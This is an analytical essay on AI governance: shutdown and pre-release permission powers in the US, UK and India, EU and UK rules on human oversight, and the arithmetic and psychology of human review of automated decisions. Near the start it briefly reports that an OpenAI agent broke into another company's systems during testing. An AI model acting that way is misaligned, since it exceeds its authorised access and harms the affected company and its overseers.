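- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes.
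- Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, which would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, has the details).

The shutdown bill shows how hard it is to define what should trigger a shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into another company's systems. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models that a company does not yet offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

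### No power to block: the United Kingdom

Britain has no comparable statute either, and ministers have not created a makeshift one. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the regulators' powers in September 2026 and described a system in which no regulator can block the release of an AI model. It called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Existing regulators have powers in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, can keep unsafe medical devices, including software, off the market. The gap in supervision is widest for general-purpose models, which belong to no single field.

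The UK has expertise in its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models by agreement with the companies. Anthropic lists the institute among the bodies that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the institute had found something alarming, it could have told the company and the government, but the company would have decided what to do because the UK had no power to act on the evidence. The US government had that power but little agreed evidence. In December 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still talking about common principles and technical standards, this time to be developed with India, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

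### India since the advisory

After withdrawing the permission rule, the Indian government spent two years arguing that it needed no AI law. Its AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 set out seven principles, called sutras, and left enforcement to each sector's regulators. The following month a minister told Parliament that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

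According to the same answer, the guidelines were not prescriptive and created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. Such guidelines cannot forbid anything by themselves. Any restriction has to come from an existing law, such as the data protection act or a banking rule, and where no such law applies, a company can deploy a high-risk system as freely as before. The minister described what the government wanted but claimed more than the guidelines can deliver.

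The Indian government's one real power to stop a deployment is section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets it block online content. It used this power against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, citing sovereignty and public order. It could block a foreign chatbot the same way, but the power would do little to stop a faulty triage tool running on a hospital's own computers.

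By June 2026, Indian ministers and officials were preparing an AI risk framework that would set rules for AI tools, including how foreign developers of the most advanced models must treat Indian users. It would also create a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for developing and running AI products. According to Business Standard, the framework would give the central government emergency powers to order a particular tool or service to stop, and officials wanted the framework partly because they lacked the legal authority to hold anyone to account. The AI Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body formed in April, was working on both the framework and a proposed AI law.

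On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on the law within a month. Soon afterwards he told a conference that the risks had crossed a "threshold" and that there must be a way to stop AI that goes out of control, but he did not say who would have the power to stop it. The Hindustan Times took his emphasis on innovation as a sign that the law would target harms rather than set up a licensing regime. Later that month, however, officials told NDTV that one option was to vet the most powerful models before release, perhaps by testing them in a sandbox. They had not decided how to define such models. A threshold of computing power is easy to apply, but a model trained with less computing power could be just as dangerous.

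The officials also said that the US had used executive powers to impose its restrictions because it had no legislation, and that "the Indian system does not allow that". This is a fair account of the law, but it is awkward for the ministry, which had tried something similar through an advisory in March 2024.

Meanwhile, the sector regulators went ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, the telecom regulator published draft guidelines on 30 October that would also make companies responsible for AI they buy from vendors and require them to report serious failures. The Reserve Bank had issued draft rules in June on how banks should manage the risks of their models, and the insurance regulator had set up a group to study the subject. Mint notes that these measures vary in scope and in how enforceable they are.

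The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 24 November officials told NDTV that it was still being vetted internally and would go to other ministries before the public. A week earlier NDTV Profit had reported that the paper might appear in December with 60 days for comment, and that the government was considering legislation in the Budget Session, which usually begins at the end of January. That would leave almost no time between the last comments and the bill. The two reports also conflict on whether drafting had begun. NDTV Profit's sources said the draft law was in its final stages, while NDTV's said drafting would come after the consultation.

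They also differ in substance. In October officials talked of vetting models before release, but in November they stressed existing laws, testing standards and liability, and did not want an entirely new regulatory system. India could do both only if an existing body vetted the models.

### Whether the state should have to agree first

The best reason to require permission before deployment is that some deployments cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back, so a stop order the next day comes too late. Software that controls a power grid can cause a blackout before any regulator begins to investigate. The case is less clear for a triage tool, because its errors harm one patient at a time and a hospital can switch it off, but patients may die before anyone notices the pattern.

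Delaying approval can also do harm. If the triage tool is better than the tired nurse it assists, patients die during each month of review whom it would have saved, and no one will ever identify them. Officials get the blame when they approve a bad system but rarely when they delay a good one, so they have reason to be slow. Frequent software changes make the problem worse, because a regulator could never finish examining every update, yet a review of only the first version would soon be out of date. Both the EU and the Gottheimer bill compromise by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, which leaves room for argument about what is substantial.

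Deadlines help reduce delays in government review. MeriTalk reports that under the Gottheimer bill, a developer may generally release its model if the government fails to finish the review in time. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also allows models to be released without a finished review when the agency is overworked. In China, a developer that gets no response may not release its model. A sensible law might set the default according to the danger, so that a late review would let an ordinary hospital tool go ahead but hold back a system with direct control of the power grid.

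Lack of expertise is a harder objection, and the Fable 5 affair only partly supports it. The US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards, by Anthropic's account, but a reported weakness still caused a crisis soon after launch. Either the weakness was trivial, as Anthropic says, and officials overreacted to evidence they could not judge, or it was serious, as the administration says, and skilled examiners had missed it. In both cases, examination before release is not enough, and the state also needs the power to act later and staff who can evaluate the evidence. Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack capacity and security clearances. That is plausible for cyberweapons but less so for hospital software, because the relevant experts work in hospitals.

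A supervisor that buys expertise from industry risks capture, in which it comes to serve the firms it supervises. Most crudely, it may treat them leniently, but a company can also use it against a competitor. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts how an Amazon researcher's warning about Fable 5 reached officials through the chief executive. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also makes its own. It may have acted in good faith, and officials would have been foolish to ignore a serious warning because of its source. Still, a permission system encourages such reports, and the public can judge them only if the authority publishes its reasons and says who supplied the evidence. Requiring permission also favours large firms, even if nobody intends it, because they can spread the cost of an application over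 more customers, as the Indian start-ups rightly argued.

Censorship is the strongest objection to requiring government permission for chatbots in India, where the 2024 advisory followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. If the government could refuse permission, companies would be under more pressure to make their chatbots avoid risky subjects. Courts would have no order to review if companies did this without being told to. China has used test questions to build political control into a technical standard.

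Defenders of permission can answer that a statute could limit the examination to physical safety and cybersecurity, require written reasons and allow an appeal. Those limits would help a lot with triage tools and grid software, which hardly involve political opinion. They would help much less with a system that a law covers because of its effect on public order, since officials would still be guessing about speech. Prior permission is therefore easiest to defend for two of Kumar's interests, life and the part of sovereignty that concerns attack and defence. For chatbots that might disturb public order, a stop power that a court can review is the safer choice, even though officials will sometimes use it too late.

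### Supervision without new inspectors

Kumar's detailed examinations would need staff, yet he wants no new inspectors. Suppose India received 238 applications a year, the number of services that China added to its register in 2024, and two examiners each spent six weeks on every application. That would take 2,856 weeks of work, or more than 60 people working full time. The six weeks are a guess, and a narrow definition of high risk would reduce the number of applications. But the government would still have to find these examiners, and they would have no time to monitor the systems already in use.

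Existing sector regulators are the obvious candidates to supervise deployment. A ministry official told the Hindustan Times that they should go ahead, because strict rules from MeitY affect everybody, while a sector regulator can be strict where the risk is greatest. The Reserve Bank already employs people who understand credit models. Its bank inspectors could add AI to their work without a new inspectorate, though they would have less time for other work.

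This works worst where Kumar is most concerned. No independent sector regulator oversees police software, so nobody outside government would examine the cameras at the railway station. General chatbots would fall to MeitY, which has a conflict of interest because it would supervise an industry whose success it has promised to deliver. The ministry also runs the country's programme to promote AI. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reports that the ministry has brought in tens of thousands of specialised chips for Indian developers under that programme.

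Private assessors are the other source of labour, and Kumar relies on them. Europe has long used them for medical devices, sometimes with bad results. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The assessors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they came. Inspectors from the French health authority discovered the fraud in 2010 during an unannounced visit to the factory. Private assessors can do most of the routine work, but a public authority must also make occasional unannounced inspections and check the assessors.

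A third method is government procurement. Vaishnaw has said that the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and that only these may bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. This is in effect prior permission without a licensing law, and if the states cooperate, it might reach state police more easily than a central statute could. Private hospitals and other private buyers could still use companies that are not on the list. The list also approves companies, although the danger usually depends on the particular system and where it is used. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* mentions a separate plan to approve individual models for official use, which would come closer to addressing that danger.

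India is also setting up an AI safety institute, which could test models for regulators that have no laboratory. It would need engineers who could earn more at the companies they test. Fees from applicants could pay their salaries, as drug companies' fees have paid for reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992. The agency's reviews became much faster, but critics have complained ever since that it depends on the industry's money.

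Kumar could keep his promise of "no new inspectors" in a narrow sense by calling these people examiners, auditors or engineers. Taken seriously, the promise means that the state would examine only a few dozen of the most dangerous systems itself and rely on companies to report what goes wrong with the rest, much as the telecom regulator proposes. The supervisor would then know only what deployers told it about those other systems, and deployers would often know only what their own overseers had noticed.

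## What the law requires of the human in the loop

A rule that "a human must be involved" gives an inspector almost nothing to check, because an official who approves every output without reviewing it would comply. Lawmakers have made this requirement more precise in two main ways. The EU's AI Act lists what the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do, such as reject its output. Under older data protection law, the test is whether any human had a real influence on a decision about a particular person.

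### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text with the 2026 amendments, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and account for misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

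The provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and failures
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
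- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

An inspector can test the override and stop functions by pressing the buttons. The difficult part of stopping is reaching a "safe state". A hospital that switches off its triage tool can go back to ranking patients by hand. Software balancing a power grid may cause a blackout if it simply stops, so its provider has to work out in advance who or what takes over.

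Understanding and interpretation are harder to check because they depend on the overseer as well as the product. Suppose the triage tool gives a patient a score of 80. A nurse who reads every score carefully could still make bad decisions if she thinks this means an 80% chance of a heart attack, when it means that the patient ranks above 80% of the others in the waiting room.

Some providers don't know enough about their own systems to explain them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions that a provider of hiring software can answer. They found that a provider building on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs. The employer who buys the software then has even less information.

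The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the Act does not require them to resist it, so a warning on the screen might be enough. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a better measure in a non-binding guide: the provider adds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the deployer checks whether the doctor notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real mistake.

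### What the deployer must do

A provider can supply a working reject button, but the deployer's staff may be afraid to use it, so Article 26 puts separate duties on the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments kept this duty, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but relaxed a more general one. Every organisation that provides or uses AI once had to ensure that its staff understood it, and now only has to take measures that support their understanding.

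The "authority" requirement probably rules out an officer who needs her superintendent's permission to reject a match. "Support" ought to include enough time, although the Act does not define support or set a minimum. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the control to carry it out. An organisation that gives her the responsibility without that power creates an illusion of human control and leaves her to take the blame when something goes wrong.

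Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A claimant who complains after that period may find that the record of the software's recommendation has been deleted. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

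According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, organisations tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves their overseers are competent. Bauer (2026) observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that outsiders can see procedure, such as who was assigned and who was trained, but that this is a poor proxy for the ability to catch a mistake. Bauer is right, although he runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the problem.

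*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a nurse attended a course, while a study could give her a hundred cases with known errors and count how many she catches. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right standard, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the overseer. Most authorities will probably begin with checklists because they can afford them.

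### Overriding an output and approving it

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so an arrangement with a human on the loop can comply. Bauer reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. That reading goes slightly too far, because the deployer has to assign people to oversight, and they have to look at the system to monitor it.

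AESIA is stricter. In its guide, it usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems and advises against review after the fact, because damage to a person's rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, software proposes how much aid a family should receive and a public official validates each amount. In another, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose that software proposes for an insulin pump. AESIA also acknowledges that human intervention in every action is often impossible when the volume is high. A Spanish ministry that followed this advice would do more than the Act requires and would need the staff to do it.

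Kumar's proposal would also go further than the Act on approval, if he means a human in the loop in the strict sense. The Act is far more detailed than his proposal about who oversees a system and what they must be able to do.

### Two people to confirm an identification

The EU requires human approval before action when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a private stadium used such a system to exclude banned supporters, one guard's confirmation of a match would not be enough to turn someone away.

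Under recital 73 of the Act (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the two people who check a match can come from different organisations, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The recital also suggests that an automatic log entry may be enough to record their checks. From that entry, an inspector could see that two people confirmed the match, and perhaps how long each took, but not whether the second guard looked at the face or just trusted his colleague.

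The requirement has a large exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police can't exempt themselves, because the exemption has to be made in law. But it can allow officers to act on a match without a second opinion, even though they can arrest the wrong person and a stadium guard can only refuse entry. When police run recorded footage through such a system, Article 26 still forbids them to rely solely on its output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

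### The delay and the unfinished standard

No provider or deployer has to meet these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The EU's stated reasons for the changes include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

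The standards matter because Article 14 is so general. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the working draft as of January 2026, which covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. The drafters have since split it up. The draft of the first part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and human oversight is now the third part.

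Germany's standards body published that third part in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European standards bodies had hoped to finish by the end of the year, which left them very little time to address the comments. A copy costs at least €105.20, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN describes the document as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how many minutes an official needs for a welfare claim, or how many faces an officer can compare in an hour.

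### "Solely automated" decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing somebody a welfare benefit does. Bauer thinks that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real, which is therefore too strong for decisions about individuals.

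The exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, an organisation could avoid it by having someone approve every result. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2018 guidelines and warned organisations not to fabricate human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing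 it does not count.

Dutch judges applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. It mattered a great deal that Uber had to produce the evidence, because the drivers could not have known what happened inside its review team.

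In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to a step before the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

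The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her less information. The judgment means that an organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having a human act on the score. If a welfare office nearly always follows a contractor's risk score, the contractor may legally be making the decisions.

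The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. But officials may agree with a score almost every time either because they are careless or because the score is almost always right. A court therefore has to look at how they reach their decisions as well as how often they agree with the score.

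### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether certain kinds of involvement are meaningful.

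The UK's data protection regulator had already said in its guidance on AI that human review must be more than a token gesture. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it against other available information, and have the authority to go against it.

Britain put this test into statute but reduced the consequences of failing it. The EU forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. Britain now generally allows them if the organisation tells the person, lets her respond, and gives her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps the stricter approach for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A British company that can't show meaningful human involvement will therefore often have to offer a review afterwards, while an EU company might have to stop making such decisions.

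A real review of the few decisions that people challenge may help those affected more than a few seconds of attention to every decision. But it helps only those who complain, and many people who lose a benefit don't know that the decision was wrong.

### Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. A department answers a long questionnaire about a system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. The United States regulates its federal agencies' use of AI through M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies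 as well.

| Rule | Who must be able to do what | At which moment | How it is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision; at levels I and II the system may decide alone | Before the decision | The department publishes its impact assessment; level IV systems need Treasury Board approval |
| US M-25-21 | Trained operators must be able to interpret the output and act on it, with human intervention suited to the use | During use, as the agency judges suitable | The agency documents its testing and impact assessment, or its chief AI officer signs a waiver |
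| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People must manage and supervise high-impact AI | During operation, with no fixed point | The operator keeps documents; the science ministry can investigate and order changes |

Canada's rule for its higher levels is the closest to what Kumar seems to want and the easiest to check, because it depends on whether a person made the final decision. But a department could meet it by having an official sign whatever the system recommends. The department also fills in the questionnaire that determines whether it needs a human, although publication gives outsiders a chance to object.

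The American memorandum leaves most of the judgment to the agency that wants to use the system. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. A waiver can excuse them from a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. In South Korea, human supervision is one of several duties, along with risk management and explaining results. An operator can be fined for failing to provide human supervision only if it ignores a correction order, and the government has promised companies at least a year without fines.

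### An official who approves 200 refusals an hour

Suppose a welfare agency uses software that assesses claims and recommends which ones to refuse. An official sees the claimant's name, the recommendation and a one-line reason, and presses a button to approve or reject the recommendation. She approves 200 refusals an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Reading each file would take about six minutes.

She is a human in the loop even on the strict definition, since no refusal takes effect until she clicks. The arrangement also satisfies Canada's rule on paper, because a human makes the final decision. If the department's questionnaire put the system at level II, the rule would not require her. The agency would probably satisfy South Korea's rule if it had named people to supervise the software and kept the documents. The arrangement ought to fail under the American memorandum, because 18 seconds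 is hardly suitable oversight of a decision about someone's income, but the agency itself would decide whether it fails.

The provider may well have met its obligations under the AI Act, since its software gives a reason, links to the file and has a working reject button. If it designed the screen for approving claims in bulk, the design may not meet the requirement of effective oversight. Otherwise, the failure is mainly the agency's. An official who has no time to open the file lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. If her managers also mark her down for every claim she holds up, she has no real authority to reject one.

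The arrangement fails most clearly under the GDPR. The official can't consider all the relevant data in 18 seconds, so the refusals are probably solely automated despite her click. The agency can't rely on a contract, and consent from someone who needs the money is hardly freely given, so the refusals are unlawful unless a law authorises automated refusals with proper safeguards. In Britain her involvement would also fail the "meaningful" test, but the agency could generally continue if it offered claimants the required safeguards. If the refusals relied on health data, as they would for a disability benefit, the stricter rules would apply.

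The agency could defend the speed if the software refuses only simple claims, such as pension claims from people below pension age, because 18 seconds is plenty of time to compare a date of birth with the rule. But 18 seconds is too short if the software has judged that a claimant is secretly living with a partner, because the official would have to read the evidence and perhaps ring the claimant.

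Records would help show which kind of refusal she is approving and whether she reads them. AESIA recommends that the system store both what it proposed and what the official decided. In a month of seven-hour days, she would decide about 29,000 cases. If she changed none of them, either the software is extraordinarily good or she has stopped checking, and the agency could find out which by giving her a test batch that includes wrong refusals. If she approved most of those, her training certificate would be weak evidence of oversight. Spending six minutes on every file would take 20 officials instead of one, and the agency probably bought the software to avoid paying for the extra staff.

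## When a human check reduces errors

The welfare agency could hire all 20 officials, give them six minutes for each file, and still make more mistakes than its software would make alone. Careful people correct some wrong outputs, but they also change some right ones. For yes-or-no decisions, three numbers determine which effect is larger:

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
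- *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer corrects.
- *f* is the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes.

After the check, the system's errors that the overseer missed make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all decisions, and the errors she added make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Without her it would be *e*, so the check reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

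Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, and the overseer corrects half of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones.

| Share wrong (*e*) | Errors without a check | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,900 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 1,490 |

The overseer is equally good in every row. As the system improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change. The break-even point is *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is just under 2% here. Catching every error would lower it only to about 1%, while wrongly changing just one in a thousand correct outputs would lower it to 0.2%. For an accurate system, an overseer who rarely changes correct outputs is therefore more useful than one who catches every error.

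### When a missed error kills

The table counts every error equally, which is wrong for a hospital. Suppose the triage software errs only by classifying seriously ill patients as able to wait, and the nurse errs only by moving stable patients up the queue. At *e* = 1%, she saves 500 people from a dangerous wait and sends 990 to a doctor sooner than necessary. Errors rise by 490, but the check is worth having if a missed emergency is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary early examination, and most people would say it is hundreds of times as bad.

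In general, if a missed error does *C* times as much harm as a wrong change, the check is worth having when *e* × *d* × *C* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f*. Kumar's focus on human life therefore makes sense even for very accurate systems. But the result depends on the nurse's wrong changes being less harmful than the errors she catches. If some of her 990 wrong changes send urgent patients back to the waiting room, the check may cause deaths as well as prevent them. The hospital could reduce that risk by letting her raise a patient's priority on her own authority but not lower it.

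In welfare, how much weight to give each kind of error is a political choice. A finance ministry may worry most about paying people who don't qualify, while a claimant may worry most about losing her rent money.

### Rare targets and false alerts

The share of wrong outputs also depends on which outputs reach the overseer. Suppose the police compare one million people's faces with a watch list, and 100 of those people are wanted. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones because so few of the people scanned are wanted, so only about one flagged person in 12 is wanted.

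The vendor could honestly advertise 99.9% accuracy, since the software is wrong about roughly 1,010 people in a million. But the officer sees only the alerts, and 92% of those are wrong, so her check is very valuable. Even if she rejects 90% of the false alerts and only 10% of the true ones, the gate would still lock in front of more innocent people (100) than wanted ones (81).

Reviewing only flagged cases saves much work but leaves errors in unflagged cases uncorrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this trade-off for the main American food assistance programme. In its base case, software flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, so together they fix 64% of detectable errors. Raising the reviewers' correction rate from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the study's target from 17 to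 21. Raising the software's detection rate over the same range has the same effect. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, brings the number to at least 24 in each of these variants. These results rest on assumptions rather than a trial, but they show that a government can gain as much from better reviewers as from better software.

### How many reviewers, and how many minutes

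Reviewing 100,000 decisions a day at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours without a break. If the system runs every day of the year and each person works 220 days, the agency needs more than 1,000 reviewers. At *e* = 10%, avoiding one error takes an average of 73 minutes of review. At *e* = 2%, it takes 250 hours, because 100,000 reviews reduce the number of errors by only 20.

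The obvious way to save time is to spend less of it on each case. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) estimates the effect with a formula from search theory, which the military developed for finding hidden objects. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If reviewers find half the errors in three minutes, κ is about 4.3 minutes, and they find half the remaining errors in each additional three minutes. The next table applies this formula to 100,000 decisions with *e* = 10% and *f* = 1%.

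| Time per case | Reviewers needed | *d* | Errors with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1,250 | 75% | 3,400 |
| 3 minutes | 625 | 50% | 5,900 |
| 1 minute | 209 | 21% | about 8,840 |
| 18 seconds | 63 | 7% | about 10,230 |

If each check took 18 seconds, the pace of the official who approves 200 refusals an hour, the agency would pay 63 people and end up with more errors than it would have without them. This assumes that *f* stays at 1%. A hurried official who approves nearly everything would wrongly change very few decisions, and her check would then add or remove almost no errors.

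A tool that makes errors easier to find lowers κ, so reviewers can spend less time on a check without making it worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. With an AI assistant, reviewers spent 26% less time on each case and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

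More accurate software can also increase the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half, and a supervisor who looks only at the error rate would record this as progress.

### Why people miss rare errors

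So far we have assumed that *d* stays the same as *e* falls. In practice, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they are in an accurate system.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated it in a simulated baggage check where volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professional training does not eliminate the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

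Very rare errors may be even harder to catch. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An overseer might therefore be good at catching an AI system's usual mistakes but bad at catching unusual ones.

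Researchers disagree about the cause. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list three possibilities: people stop searching too soon, they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or they press the usual button out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and mostly blame wandering attention. The cause matters for the remedy, since an "undo" button helps only with slips of the finger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to fix the problem in seven ways, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. (Seeded test cases, which an employer mixes into ordinary work, rest on a similar idea.)

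Even a perfectly attentive overseer would have reason to check less as the system improved. In one of Lijo's examples, κ is five minutes, and an error takes ten minutes to repair if she catches it and 600 minutes if she doesn't. To minimise the total time lost, she would check each case for about 12 minutes if 10% were wrong, and for about four minutes if 2% were wrong. Below 0.85%, she would not check at all. In the first two cases, 0.85% of the outputs would still be wrong after her check, so better software would save her time without improving the final decisions. Employers could try paying her to stay alert, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to do this increases as the AI becomes more accurate.

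Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets usually raise fewer false alarms too, so *f* tends to fall along with *d*. This partly offsets the harm from a lower *d*. Suppose that, for the system that is wrong 1% of the time, *d* falls from 50% to 30% and *f* falls from 1% to 0.2%. The check would then reduce the original 1,000 errors to 898, instead of raising them to 1,490. A check on an accurate system may therefore do less harm than the first table suggests, but it also achieves little.

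### Watching for hours

Time on the job is a separate problem, especially for a human on the loop, who may wait hours for something to go wrong. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. Norman Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. They had to report each time it jumped a double step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the design, which included sessions of one and two hours.

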